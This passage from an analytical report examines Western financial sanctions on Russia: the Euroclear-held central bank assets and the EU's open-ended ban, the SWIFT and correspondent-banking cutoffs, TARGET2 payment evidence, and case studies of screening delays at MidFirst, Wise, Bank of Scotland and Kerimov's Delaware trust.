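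The surplus also went to exporters rather than to the central bank, and much of it became foreign assets of Russian companies and banks or paid off their foreign debts. The central bank could no longer put money into dollars or euros in the West, so it could not rebuild the kind of reserves it had lost. The surplus built up over months, while the reserves would have been most useful in the first week. By the morning of 28 February, the rouble had lost more than 30 percent of its value and the central bank had raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent.

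The rouble recovered much of this loss within five weeks. Itskhoki and Mukhin (2022) showed in *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate* why this recovery was poor evidence that the freeze had failed, although many people took it as proof. In their model, freezing a country's assets weakens its currency, while restricting its imports strengthens it because people need less foreign currency. The two measures can do the same damage to living standards. Russia faced both, and its own capital controls also supported the rouble.

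The export argument is therefore only partly right. Russia's export earnings let it pay for imports without the frozen $300 billion, which made the freeze much less painful than the governments that imposed it had hoped. But Russia did not get any of the frozen money back, and by 2023 its surplus had fallen to about $50 billion, leaving it with less money to spare.

### Euroclear's Russian cash

The allies had frozen about €300 billion in all, according to Kommersant's *Echos* (2026). Most of it was at Euroclear. As in Libya, the freeze depended on one institution, but in Russia's case a court or a parliament could tell which institution it was.

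Russia's bonds gradually turned into cash as they matured. The issuers paid Euroclear, which would normally have passed the money to the Bank of Russia but now had to keep it. In 2022, the cash on Euroclear's balance sheet rose by €88.7 billion to €119.9 billion, according to ETF Stream's *Euroclear profits given unprecedented 241m boost by Russia sanctions*. At the end of June 2026, Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion of a €241 billion balance sheet. Those assets had reached €204 billion by the end of September, according to Мамаев (2026) in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*, written for the Russian state outlet Vesti. These totals include money belonging to other sanctioned Russians.

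Euroclear invests the cash and earns interest on it. The annual figures below come from Interfax's *Euroclear's income from frozen Russian assets down 23% in Q1* (2026), except the 2026 figure, which comes from Vesti.

| Period | Interest income |
|---|---|
| 2022 | €0.8 billion |
| 2023 | €4.4 billion |
| 2024 | €6.9 billion |
| 2025 | €5.0 billion |
| January to September 2026 | €3.6 billion |

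The income has fallen since 2024 because interest rates have. Most of it now goes to the EU to support Ukraine, about €8 billion so far, and Belgium taxes part of the rest. Under the American rules that applied to Libya, interest on blocked money stays in the blocked account. The EU holds that the cash accumulating at Euroclear does not belong to the Bank of Russia, which only has a claim on Euroclear for what it is owed. The nominal value of that claim is unchanged, but inflation has been reducing its real value since 2022.

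### The EU's open-ended ban

Until December 2025, the EU had to renew its freeze every six months by a unanimous vote, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained, so a single government could have released the money. On 12 December 2025, the EU adopted a separate ban under its economic emergency powers, which don't require unanimity. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) forbids any direct or indirect transfer of the Bank of Russia's assets. The ban has no fixed end date but lapses once Russia has stopped the war and paid Ukraine enough reparations for rebuilding, and Russia's actions no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy.

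The Council calls the ban temporary and requires the Commission to review it every year. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) calls it effectively permanent and argues that it is unlawful because the EU used an economic power for what is mainly foreign policy. If a court agreed, the freeze would again depend on the vote held every six months.

The EU also considered financing Ukraine with the frozen assets, but the plan collapsed that same winter over Belgian opposition, and the EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Belgium had reason to worry, because Euroclear had core capital of about €9.2 billion in mid-2026, less than a twentieth of the Russian assets on its books. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reported in November that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said no amount of capital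 would let it survive a unilateral confiscation or forced transfer, and that its shareholders, including the Belgian state, would be the first to have to help.

The Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200 billion in 2025 and won in May 2026. A Moscow court rejected Euroclear's appeal on 16 July. EU law bars enforcement of the judgment inside the EU, but Russia could try to collect from Euroclear's assets elsewhere. A week after the appeal failed, the EU changed its rules so that European courts can forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments in other countries. The Bank suspects that Euroclear helped to write the change. It has asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff for related documents, and the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

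In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to reconsider using Russia's frozen assets (Meduza, *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate*, 2026). They had not persuaded the EU by 27 November, when its leaders ended a summit without agreeing on a further €45 billion loan to Ukraine. Eyal wrote the next day that costs were rising and the assets were still in dispute (*Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026). The leaders will discuss the loan again in mid-December, and the Commission's first review of the open-ended ban is due by the end of the year.

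## Cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT and correspondent accounts

The allies shut Russia's central bank out of its Western reserves within two days of announcing the ban, but they gave some of Russia's commercial banks up to a month. They used three tools on these banks in the same few weeks, of which only blocking froze any money. The United States blocked VTB, the country's second-largest bank, and told American banks to close the correspondent accounts of Sberbank, the largest. The EU made SWIFT disconnect seven banks, including VTB.

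According to the U.S. Treasury (2022), VTB and Sberbank together held more than half of all Russian banking assets, and Russian banks traded about $46 billion of foreign currency a day, four-fifths of it in dollars. All dates below are in 2022.

| Measure | Announced | Legal act | Took effect | Wind-down licence ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blocking of VTB | 24 February | 24 February | at once | 26 March |
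| British freeze on VTB | 24 February | 24 February | at once | 27 March |
| US closure of Sberbank's correspondent accounts | 24 February | 24 February | 26 March | none |
| EU removal of seven banks from SWIFT | 26 February | 1 March, published 2 March | 12 March | none |

### The freeze on VTB

The Treasury announced that VTB's assets at American institutions would be "instantly frozen", and it also designated 20 VTB subsidiaries. OFAC then allowed 30 days for winding down business with VTB, without releasing the bank's balances. According to OFAC's *Is there a wind-down period for transactions involving the Russian financial institutions*, an American bank could collect a loan it had made to VTB or claim the collateral, but it could not take the money from VTB's blocked account. If it owed VTB money, it had to pay into a blocked account. It could close VTB's correspondent account, but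 the balance stayed frozen. The licence did not let it keep processing VTB's everyday payments.

A second licence, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2022), did reduce the amount frozen by letting American banks reject new payments involving VTB until 26 March instead of blocking them. A foreign company that sent dollars to a VTB customer before then might get its money back. But if VTB had sent the payment itself, from an account at a third bank abroad, a rejection returned the money to VTB.

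Two other blocked banks, Novikombank and Promsvyazbank, got neither licence. Novikombank mainly serves the Russian defence industry, and OFAC seems to have judged that blocking its payments would affect fewer innocent parties.

Britain was more generous to VTB than the United States was. It listed the bank on 24 February, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, and issued its own 30-day licence the next day. OFSI's *General Licence INT/2022/1272278* (2022) did not require money that became due to VTB during the wind-down to go into a frozen account. A London firm that closed out a losing trade with VTB could pay what it owed, and VTB could take the money out of Britain. In the United States the same payment would have gone into a blocked account. OFSI's notice mentions no limit on how much money could leave this way.

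### Sberbank's thirty days

The order against Sberbank, Directive 2, also covered 25 of its subsidiaries. American banks had to close these institutions' correspondent accounts by 12:01 a.m. on 26 March and reject their payments from then on. The sanctions specialist Rietbroek pointed out that dollar payments involving Sberbank could still clear until that deadline.

Sberbank could also withdraw the dollars it already had in New York, because Directive 2 did not block any assets. The rules for a related Russia programme, reproduced by CustomsMobile, explicitly allow a US bank closing a foreign bank's correspondent account to send the remaining balance to that bank's account outside the United States. VTB lost the use of its US balances on 24 February, while Sberbank had a month to move its own.

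OFAC's directive gave Sberbank 30 days' notice, and the text in the Federal Register gives the same notice to any bank that OFAC adds later. Britain also allowed 30 days when it restricted clearing and correspondent banking, under OFSI's *General Licence INT/2022/1277778* (2022). Much of the loss from closing accounts instantly would fall on the sanctioning country's own banks, which have loans and currency trades in progress with the bank they cut off.

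Energy better explains why Sberbank got the milder treatment. The Treasury allowed energy payments under these sanctions, as it did four days later under those on the central bank. Gazprombank, the third-largest bank and a close partner of the energy industry, faced only limits on raising new debt and equity in the United States. The EU likewise left Sberbank and Gazprombank off its SWIFT list because they handled most payments for Russian oil and gas, according to *Russia's war on Ukraine*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022).

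### How SWIFT disconnected seven banks

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) came into force on 2 March but did not prohibit messaging services to the seven banks until 12 March. It gives no reason for the ten-day delay. SWIFT's *Ukraine and Russia Geopolitical Issues and Sanctions Customer FAQs* (2022), which the cooperative kept updating, describes what happened during the delay.

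SWIFT first had to match the seven named banks to the codes banks use to address each other on its network. The EU ban also covered any company in Russia that was more than half owned by one of the seven, and SWIFT found seven such subsidiaries. Some of the 14 institutions had more than one code. SWIFT told its users on 2 March which institutions it would remove, and confirmed the 16 codes on 4 March. It also notified the banks concerned and the service bureaus that connect some banks to the network, and postponed some of its other software releases to make room for this work.

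SWIFT advised other banks to revoke the authorisations that let them exchange messages with the seven Russian banks, and to delete those banks' codes from their payment software so that it would refuse to send them anything. Other banks also had to deal with payments in progress, because SWIFT warned that it would discard any message still queued when the seven were disconnected and that nobody could retrieve it afterwards.

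SWIFT scheduled the disconnection for between 10:00 and 23:00 GMT on Saturday 12 March. After that, messages to the seven banks came back with an error code. The network also refused messages that carried a removed bank's code in certain structured fields, such as the one for the beneficiary. It did not check the free-text fields, so it would carry a message with "for onward credit to VTB" in the remarks, leaving the banks along the way to catch it.

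Later that month, the EU gave three Belarusian banks eleven days' notice before cutting them off, so the interval was probably meant to give SWIFT and its users time to prepare rather than as a concession to the banks. It still gave the Russian banks more warning. The allies had already announced the removals on 26 February, two weeks before they took effect, and the European Parliament had first called for Russia's exclusion in 2014.

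### What removal from SWIFT left open

Disconnecting a bank from SWIFT does not freeze its assets. The EU did not freeze VTB's assets until 8 April, according to the list of measures compiled for *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024). For almost four weeks before that, VTB was off SWIFT but could still legally use any euros it had in EU banks, if it could get an instruction to them. The same was true of Otkritie, Sovcombank and Novikombank. EU law did not stop VTB from emptying its European accounts until six weeks after the American freeze.

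The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) confirmed that EU firms could still do permitted business with a bank removed from SWIFT, so long as the EU had not frozen its assets, and could confirm payment orders by paper, fax or email. The SWIFT ban had no exceptions, even for margin calls, which are demands for more collateral on an open trade. It covered the removed banks' foreign branches, which are legally part of their parent, but not their subsidiaries outside Russia, which are separate companies under local law.

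Russia also had its own messaging network, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS), which it had started building in 2014 after the first calls to remove Russia from SWIFT. SPFS had more than 400 users, most of them in Russia or other former Soviet republics, and in 2021 it carried about a fifth of Russia's domestic transfers (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, 2023). By April 2022 it had users in 52 countries, up from 12, and the Bank of Russia had stopped publishing the users' names.

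China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is a more capable alternative because it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. In 2021 it processed about 80 trillion yuan, or $12.7 trillion. But Cipriani and colleagues estimate that its payment volume was only about 0.3 percent of SWIFT's. Most CIPS payments also still used SWIFT for their messages.

The simplest way around the ban was to use a Russian bank that was still connected. An importer with an account at VTB could open another at Sberbank or Gazprombank and pay its foreign suppliers from there. The paper *Russia's ban from SWIFT* argued that the "nuclear option" would be a rule forbidding Western correspondent banks to deal with any Russian bank, with no exceptions for food, gas or oil, and that people were wrong to use the term for removal from SWIFT.

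The allies closed these gaps slowly. The EU removed Sberbank, Rosselkhozbank and Credit Bank of Moscow from SWIFT on 14 June 2022, again eleven days after the legal act. It froze Sberbank's assets that July, nearly five months after the United States had ordered its accounts closed. Rosbank and Tinkoff Bank followed in February 2023. The United States did not block Gazprombank until November 2024, 33 months into the war. In July 2025 the EU banned most transactions with the banks on its SWIFT list to address the fax-and-email gap.

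### Iran's removals in 2012 and 2018

SWIFT had already disconnected Iran's main banks in 2012. In February of that year, US legislation threatened it with sanctions if it continued to serve designated Iranian banks. SWIFT said it would stop once the EU had made its position clear. On 15 March the EU prohibited messaging services to Iranian banks it had already sanctioned, including the central bank, and SWIFT complied. The banks returned to the network in 2016 under the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

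The second removal came after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks it was sanctioning again. The EU had stayed in the agreement and no European law required SWIFT to act, but SWIFT disconnected the banks anyway, citing the stability of the global financial system. It had resisted pressure to disconnect Myanmar's banks in 2004 and Israel's and Russia's in 2014, but in those cases it faced neither a binding law nor a threat of American sanctions against itself.

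Iran's banks had six months to prepare in 2018, compared with two weeks for Russia's, but the extra time does not seem to have produced a good substitute for SWIFT. In 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a clearing house called INSTEX to let European firms trade with Iran without SWIFT. It matched payments on each side, so a European importer that owed money to Iran could instead pay a European exporter that Iran owed. Money had to cross the border only if imports and exports didn't balance. The first transaction, for medical equipment, came in March 2020, and Cipriani and colleagues found that INSTEX was largely unused after that. Many firms probably feared American penalties for trading with Iran at all, however the payments were made.

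Iran eventually found other ways to move money. Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that traced about $9 billion of Iranian money through American accounts in 2024. The money moved through correspondent banks, and removing a bank from SWIFT does not in itself close its accounts with them. According to Semafor's *Yuan's growing clout undermines Washington* (2026), Iran now also takes payment in yuan and cryptocurrency and uses a Chinese alternative to SWIFT.

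### What payment records show

Drott and colleagues, two of whom worked at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had access to confidential records from TARGET2. This was the eurozone's main system for large payments until March 2023 and handled about 350,000 a day. Russian banks could not join it directly, but they appeared in its records when they sent or received euros through a correspondent bank in the EU. For the 2022 sanctions, the researchers followed more than 500 Russian bank accounts from January 2021 to March 2023. They compared sanctioned banks with other Russian banks before and after each EU measure, using this model:

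payments = exp(β × sanction + bank effect + day effect) × error

The sanction variable is 1 on days when a measure applies to the bank and 0 otherwise. The bank effect accounts for lasting differences between banks, and the day effect accounts for anything that hit all Russian banks at once, such as a fall in trade. A measure with coefficient β changes payments by e^β − 1. For the EU's 2014 sanctions, β was −0.887 for incoming payments, a fall of 59 percent. The 2022 coefficients correspond to much larger falls.

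| EU measure | Change in euros received | Change in euros sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new loans and securities | −89% | −90% |
| Asset freeze | −99.2% | −99.3% |
| Between announcement of SWIFT removal and its effect | −99.1% | −99.3% |
| Removal from SWIFT | more than −99.9% | more than −99.9% |

Payments had nearly stopped before SWIFT disconnected any banks. The delay gave the listed banks time to send their euros elsewhere, but hardly any went through TARGET2. The number of banks still exchanging payments with them fell by 88 percent for incoming payments and 93 percent for outgoing ones. These declines were less steep than the fall in value, so some small payments evidently continued.

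Drott and colleagues overstate the effect of removal from SWIFT when they conclude that it was the largest of the three measures' effects. An asset freeze also stopped more than 99 percent of payments, so the two measures differ only in how close they came to stopping all of them. The model also includes only the EU's measures, although the law firm Davis Polk noted that the United States and Britain had blocked all seven banks before the EU acted. A German bank that stopped paying VTB in early March might have done so because of SWIFT, but it might equally have feared for its own business in New York, and the data cannot show which.

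When the researchers repeated the analysis with each pair of banks as the unit, the effects of asset freezes and SWIFT removal were still large, at 98 percent or more. The effect of the ban on loans and securities disappeared, so the figure of about 90 percent for that ban is much less reliable.

A 99.9 percent fall in a bank's TARGET2 payments also does not mean that its total foreign payments fell by as much, because TARGET2 records only some of them. The Bundesbank's *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023) cautions that removed banks could still use other channels and systems, including CIPS, and that the study did not look for evasion. TARGET2 would not normally record a transfer between two customers of the same European bank either.

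In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) studied correspondent relationships between banks worldwide, rather than payments, from 2021 to 2025, when the number of sanctioned banks rose sharply. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the share of banks with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before sanctions to 28 percent after, among banks that reported at least one correspondent. For the euro it fell from 85 to 22 percent, and for the pound from 53 to 9 percent. These figures probably understate the loss, because they exclude banks that lost every correspondent.

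More than a quarter of the sanctioned banks in that group therefore kept some access to dollars, though it was worse than before. They lost their links to the large American banks at the centre of the network, where ten banks account for 77 percent of a standard measure of importance. A payment to a bank in one of their main trading partners typically passed through about a third more links than before. Each extra bank charges a fee, makes its own checks and may refuse the payment. However, a reported correspondent shows only that a route exists, not how much money moves through it.

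The two studies disagree about how much sanctions affected unsanctioned Russian banks. Drott and colleagues found that these banks' euro payments did no worse than those of banks in Armenia or Azerbaijan, and concluded that any spillover was small. Their comparison with Chinese banks suggests a larger spillover, with a relative fall of about half. Matvos and Neiman found that unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar also lost Western correspondents, probably because the correspondents feared further sanctions or the cost of compliance. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the TARGET2 records end in March 2023, while the data on correspondents continue for two more years.

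If unsanctioned banks lose their connections too, customers of a sanctioned bank gain less by switching to them. But these banks then have a reason to look for routes that Western governments do not control. In 2021, the dollar or the euro offered the shortest route from Belarusian banks to more than 80 percent of foreign financial institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025, the dollar and euro together offered the shortest route to fewer than half, and the yuan to about a fifth, more than the dollar alone. Outside the four heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point.

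## The delay between a sanctions listing and a blocked account

When OFAC adds names to the SDN List, each bank has to work out whether any of them belongs to a customer. Banks around the world knew within hours that the United States had blocked VTB because it was front-page news, but most designations get far less attention. MidFirst Bank in Oklahoma City took two weeks to find two customers who had been added to the list, and OFAC later published the times and values of the payments the bank had let through.

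### MidFirst Bank

OFAC designated two MidFirst Bank customers at 12:36 p.m. on Monday 21 September 2020, under sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to OFAC's (2022) finding of violation, MidFirst processed five payments for them that afternoon and 29 more over the next two weeks. The bank blocked the accounts on 5 October.

| Period | Payments | Value | Share of value |
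|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September, 2:00 to 5:48 p.m. | 5 | $604,000 | 98.4% |
| 22 September to 5 October | 29 | $9,879 | 1.6% |
| Total | 34 | $613,879 | 100% |

If MidFirst had re-checked all its customers overnight and blocked the two accounts by morning, it would have cut the latency from fourteen days to less than one. But it would have stopped only the 29 later payments:

$9,879 ÷ $613,879 = 1.6 percent

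To catch all the money, MidFirst had to block the accounts before 2:00 p.m., 84 minutes after the designation.

Less money left the bank than these totals suggest. Two of the afternoon's payments, worth $400,000, only moved money between one customer's own accounts at MidFirst. At most $213,879 left the bank, and an overnight check would have caught 4.6 percent of that. The actual amount may have been lower, because OFAC does not say whether the other three large payments went into the accounts or out of them.

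The large payments made within hours of the listing look more like a reaction to it than ordinary business, because the 29 later payments averaged only $341. But OFAC gives no reason for the payments, and the customers may have planned them before the listing.

The delay arose because MidFirst misunderstood its contract with the vendor it paid to compare its customers with the SDN List. MidFirst believed that the vendor checked all customers every day. Each day, the vendor checked only new customers and existing customers who had changed their name or address. It checked all customers once a month. MidFirst also ran its own monthly check, but the first one after the designation fell on the same day as the vendor's, so it saved no time.

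If a bank checks its customers against the list monthly, it can hold a listed person's account for up to 30 days without knowing it, and the average delay is about 15 days. MidFirst's delay of 14 days was therefore typical for its system. In November 2020, the bank began re-checking every customer by hand whenever OFAC changed the list. A month later, its vendor began checking all customers more often.

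OFAC did not fine MidFirst. It counted in the bank's favour that 98 percent of the value had moved within hours of the designation. That makes sense when judging how careless the bank was, but those hours mattered far more to the freeze than the two weeks that followed. *OFAC to Banks*, a note on the case by the law firm Hunton, advised banks to monitor for sanctions continuously, although OFAC said each bank should set the frequency of its checks according to its own risk.

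### How screening works

Many banks get new names through a vendor, which reformats the official data files and may combine several governments' lists. The bank's software then compares the new names with its customer records. Those records need to include the owners and directors of business customers, or the software will miss a company that belongs to a listed person.

The separate check on payments is most useful for catching outsiders who send money to the bank's customers or receive it from them. MidFirst evidently relied on the customer check to identify its own account holders, since 34 payments went through.

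The software cannot insist on an exact match, because a Russian or Arabic name may have several spellings in Latin letters. Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022) spells the same man's first name both Suleiman and Suleyman. Banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. A simple version counts the letters it must change, add or delete to turn one name into the other:

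similarity = 1 − (letters changed ÷ letters in the longer name)

Suleiman and Suleyman differ by one letter in eight, so their similarity is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. If the bank sets its software to raise an alert at 0.85, it will find a listed man under either spelling. At 0.90, it will miss him if his account uses the spelling that isn't on the list. Commercial systems use more elaborate scores, but the bank still has to choose a threshold, and a lower one flags more innocent people.

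Those false alarms can take up a lot of staff time. Suppose a bank has a million customers, three of whom are on the list, and its software wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand. The software raises about 1,000 false alerts along with the three true ones. If each takes ten minutes to review, staff need about 167 hours, or about two working days for a team of ten. Unless the bank suspends flagged accounts during the review, the three listed customers can keep spending.

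Among firms that screen their customers repeatedly, 95 percent had found no listed customer since 2022, according to *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which uses figures that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collects from the firms it supervises. Staff at these firms have dismissed every alert they reviewed in that time, which probably makes it easier to dismiss a real one.

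### Where Wise lost five days

OFSI's *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023) breaks down the delay at Wise, a London payments company, and is the source for the times below. At 11:05 a.m. on 29 June 2022, OFSI listed a person whom the report does not name. This person owned or controlled a company with a Wise account, and British law also freezes the funds of companies that a listed person owns or controls.

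| Step | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor adds the name to its list | 30 June, 00:59 | 13 h 54 min |
| Wise's software finds a possible match and suspends the account | 30 June, 04:20 | 3 h 21 min |
| A member of staff reviews the alert and refers it to specialists | 1 July, 05:24 | 25 h 4 min |
| Staff review it again and block the debit card | 4 July, 11:02 | 77 h 38 min |

The whole process took three minutes less than five days, and human review took up 86 percent of that time. The last step took so long because the first reviewer referred the case on a Friday, nobody looked at it that day, and the specialist team did not work at weekends.

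Wise had stopped transfers much earlier, though, because its software suspended the account when it raised the alert, about 17 hours after the listing. The debit card still worked. So many alerts were false that Wise let customers keep using their cards while it investigated. Three hours after the alert, an employee of the company that held the account withdrew £250 in cash. OFSI called Wise's policy inappropriate but did not fine Wise. Wise now blocks cards along with the account, and its sanctions specialists work at weekends.

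Human review is therefore the slowest step, but a bank can keep it from delaying the freeze by suspending accounts first and investigating afterwards. People the software has wrongly flagged then lose access to their money until somebody clears them. With review out of the way, the list update becomes the slowest step. At Wise, the vendor's list update took nearly 14 of the 17 hours before the suspension. If MidFirst had suspended its two customers 17 hours after their designation, it would still have missed all five of the large payments.

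### Misspellings at Bank of Scotland

A Bank of Scotland customer had been on the British sanctions list for more than two years when he opened an account at Halifax, one of the bank's brands, on 6 February 2023. A faster update would not have helped the bank. OFSI does not name him, but Greenberg Traurig's *UK’s OFSI Imposes £160,000 Penalty on Bank of Scotland* identifies him as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov.

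He used a genuine British passport. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the name in it differed from the one on the sanctions list. The first name had one changed letter and one extra letter, the surname had one changed letter, and the middle name was missing. The letter changes were common variants in transliteration from Russian. The bank's sanctions software raised no alert.

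The bank's check for politically exposed persons, people whose public office makes bribery or corruption a particular risk, flagged the customer on 7 February. That check used a commercial list that included the spelling in his passport, but the bank did not use a commercial list for sanctions. The review of the alert did not begin until 20 February. The reviewer learned from news reports that the customer had been under sanctions, but concluded that both Britain and the EU had removed him from their lists, when only the EU had. The bank's instructions did not explicitly tell reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team, and the account stayed open until an investigation of a related account exposed the mistake on 24 February.

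By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383. Four of them moved £76,000 into the account from another account at the same bank, and £75,000 of this arrived after the reviewer had found the sanctions link. Only £1,383 went out, less than 2 percent of the amount in breach, so the new account must have held about £74,600 when the bank restricted it. Bank of Scotland paid £160,000, half of what it would have owed if its parent, Lloyds Banking Group, had not reported the breach voluntarily.

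OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) concluded that banks should ask whether their software can handle spelling variants and make sure front-line staff know whom to contact. Both steps would have helped in this case, because the software failed on the first day and a member of staff had the right answer four days before the bank acted on it.

### The FCA's tests

In 2022 the FCA introduced a tool to test firms' screening software directly. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, said the tool uses a synthetic data set. According to Ashurst's *FCA review of sanctions systems and controls*, the FCA assessed over 90 firms in 2022 and 2023, some of them with this tool. By May 2026 it had reviewed the sanctions controls of more than 150 firms.

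When the test used names exactly as they appear on the British list, 90 percent of the alerts identified the right target. When the names were slightly altered, for example by a different spelling, the figure fell to 75 percent. Taken literally, these percentages measure how many alerts were correct, so they do not give the share of listed names the software missed. Performance improved as the programme went on.

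Some failures were unrelated to spelling. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits. Others had a character limit and produced no alert for names that exceeded it. If the software treated a title such as "Sir" or "Dr" as part of the name, the score could fall below the threshold. Several firms could not explain these failures without asking their vendor.

The FCA also asked firms how often they screen and how long they take.

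| Measure | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Screen customer names daily | 76% |
| Load changes to the sanctions list within one day | about two-thirds |
| Resolve alerts about customers within one working day, on average | about 44% |
| Resolve alerts about payments within one working day, on average | 47% |
| Take three to five days over alerts about customers | more than a quarter |

Firms supplied these figures themselves, and the FCA found some vendors' lists out of date or incomplete, so actual performance may be worse. In one FCA case, a retail bank's software correctly flagged a newly listed customer, but payments left the account before anyone restricted it. At another bank, staff put a marker on a frozen account but did not cancel the debit card, which the customer then used. At a third, a payment the bank had sent came back just after its original sender was listed. The bank did not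 screen the returned money again, so it refunded the sender instead of freezing the funds.

### Kerimov's trust and the time needed to find an owner

All these delays concern people whose names were on a list. Faster screening doesn't help if a listed person's money is in an account under an unlisted name. The government, or somebody who handles the money, first has to discover whose it is, which can take years.

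OFAC designated Suleiman Kerimov, a billionaire and Russian senator, on 6 April 2018. Heritage Trust, set up in Delaware the previous July, held his American investments, according to OFAC. Under OFAC's interpretation, the trust's assets became blocked property the day he was designated, but OFAC did not notify the trust until 23 June 2022. The trust then held about $1.3 billion. Measured from the designation, the delay was more than four years, compared with two weeks at MidFirst.

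OFAC (2025) described the investigation when it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that managed one of the trust's investments. In April 2021, three years after the designation, OFAC heard about a planned transfer of shares that was said to benefit a blocked person. It took another 14 months to trace the shares to the trust, establish that Kerimov still had an interest in it and issue the notice. So for about 70 percent of the delay, OFAC appears to have had no lead on these shares.

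Screening did not help because the investment was held through companies and a trust whose names were not on the SDN List in 2019. GVA's senior managers had visited Kerimov at his estate in France in 2016, and he agreed to put $20 million into an American company. The money came from Prosperity Investments in Guernsey and went into a Delaware company that GVA had created to hold the shares. Prosperity belonged to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belonged to Heritage Trust.

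GVA knew the money was Kerimov's, because it had dealt with him in person and then with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, as his representative. After the designation, GVA asked for a legal opinion. The lawyers wrongly concluded that Prosperity was not blocked because no listed person nominally owned half of it, but they also warned that Kerimov must have no part in any sale, even indirectly. GVA then transferred the holding to the British Virgin Islands company, tried to sell it in 2019 and 2020, and prepared to distribute the shares in 2021. By April of that year the investment was worth as much as $436 million. OFAC imposed the maximum penalty of $215,988,868, of which just under $2 million was for answering a subpoena 28 months late.

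Professionals who investigate in good faith can also reach the wrong answer. In December 2025, OFAC (2025) announced a $1,092,000 settlement with an American lawyer and former government official who had managed a Russian oligarch's family trust. OFAC designated the oligarch, whom it does not name, on 6 April 2018, the same day as Kerimov. The lawyer consulted several law firms after the designation, and sanctions specialists advised that the trust did not appear to be blocked. OFAC still found 122 apparent violations. It thought the lawyer should have realised that a relative was continuing to pass on the oligarch's wishes.

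Heritage Trust was active while it escaped scrutiny. Bloomberg's *Citi Oversaw $1 Billion for Trust US Tied to Sanctioned Oligarch* (2025), which draws on bank documents, reports that Citigroup administered more than $1 billion of transactions for the trust after Kerimov's designation. That total includes deposits and existing shareholdings, so it does not measure how much money left. GVA's attempts to sell failed, and OFAC's account of the case does not identify any large sum that left the United States.

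The trust's assets nearly left the United States in 2022. OFAC says its notice prevented the "imminent liquidation and flight" of everything the trust held. Kuncha Kerimova, who created the trust, sued OFAC in 2025 to unblock it. According to Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025), her complaint confirms that the trust's controllers had decided to move the assets to a foundation in Liechtenstein through a relative who was not under sanctions. They relied on General License 34, a wind-down licence that let American trusts finish certain business with Russians.

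Kerimova denies that the money is Kerimov's. She says that she created the trust for her descendants and that its terms expressly bar him from receiving anything. Bloomberg's documents show that the trust's original funds came from him, which supports OFAC, but he could have supplied the money without keeping an interest in it. Kerimova also complains that she has no procedure for challenging the block, because OFAC's rules cover people and companies on the SDN List and Heritage Trust has never been on it. Its absence from the list also made the trust hard for other institutions to recognise until OFAC publicised its notice a week after issuing it.

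As far as anyone has shown, little money escaped during the four-year delay in freezing Kerimov's holdings, whereas nearly all the money that escaped from MidFirst left on the first afternoon. Kerimov held shares and fund interests, which take longer to sell than bank deposits take to withdraw, and the people running the trust had to approve each sale. He also had reason to leave the money where it was as long as nobody had connected it with him.

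OFAC has since dealt with similar arrangements. It designated Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, in December 2022, but did not list the four Liechtenstein foundations that held a company for his children until June 2024. By then, OFAC had already concluded that Potanin kept an interest in the foundations and had stopped their money from passing through American banks. IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, kept a sanctioned oligarch's investment for four years even though its leaders knew he had supplied the money.

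### The "without delay" standard

International rules set only a loose deadline for freezes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Recommendation 6*, a page from its Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, contains the rule that countries must freeze "without delay" the assets of terrorists whom the UN Security Council or the country itself has designated. For a UN designation, FATF's glossary defines the phrase as ideally within a matter of hours, and says that countries should interpret it in light of the need to stop the money from being moved out of reach. FATF revised the definition in June 2017 when it clarified the rules on financing weapons of mass destruction.

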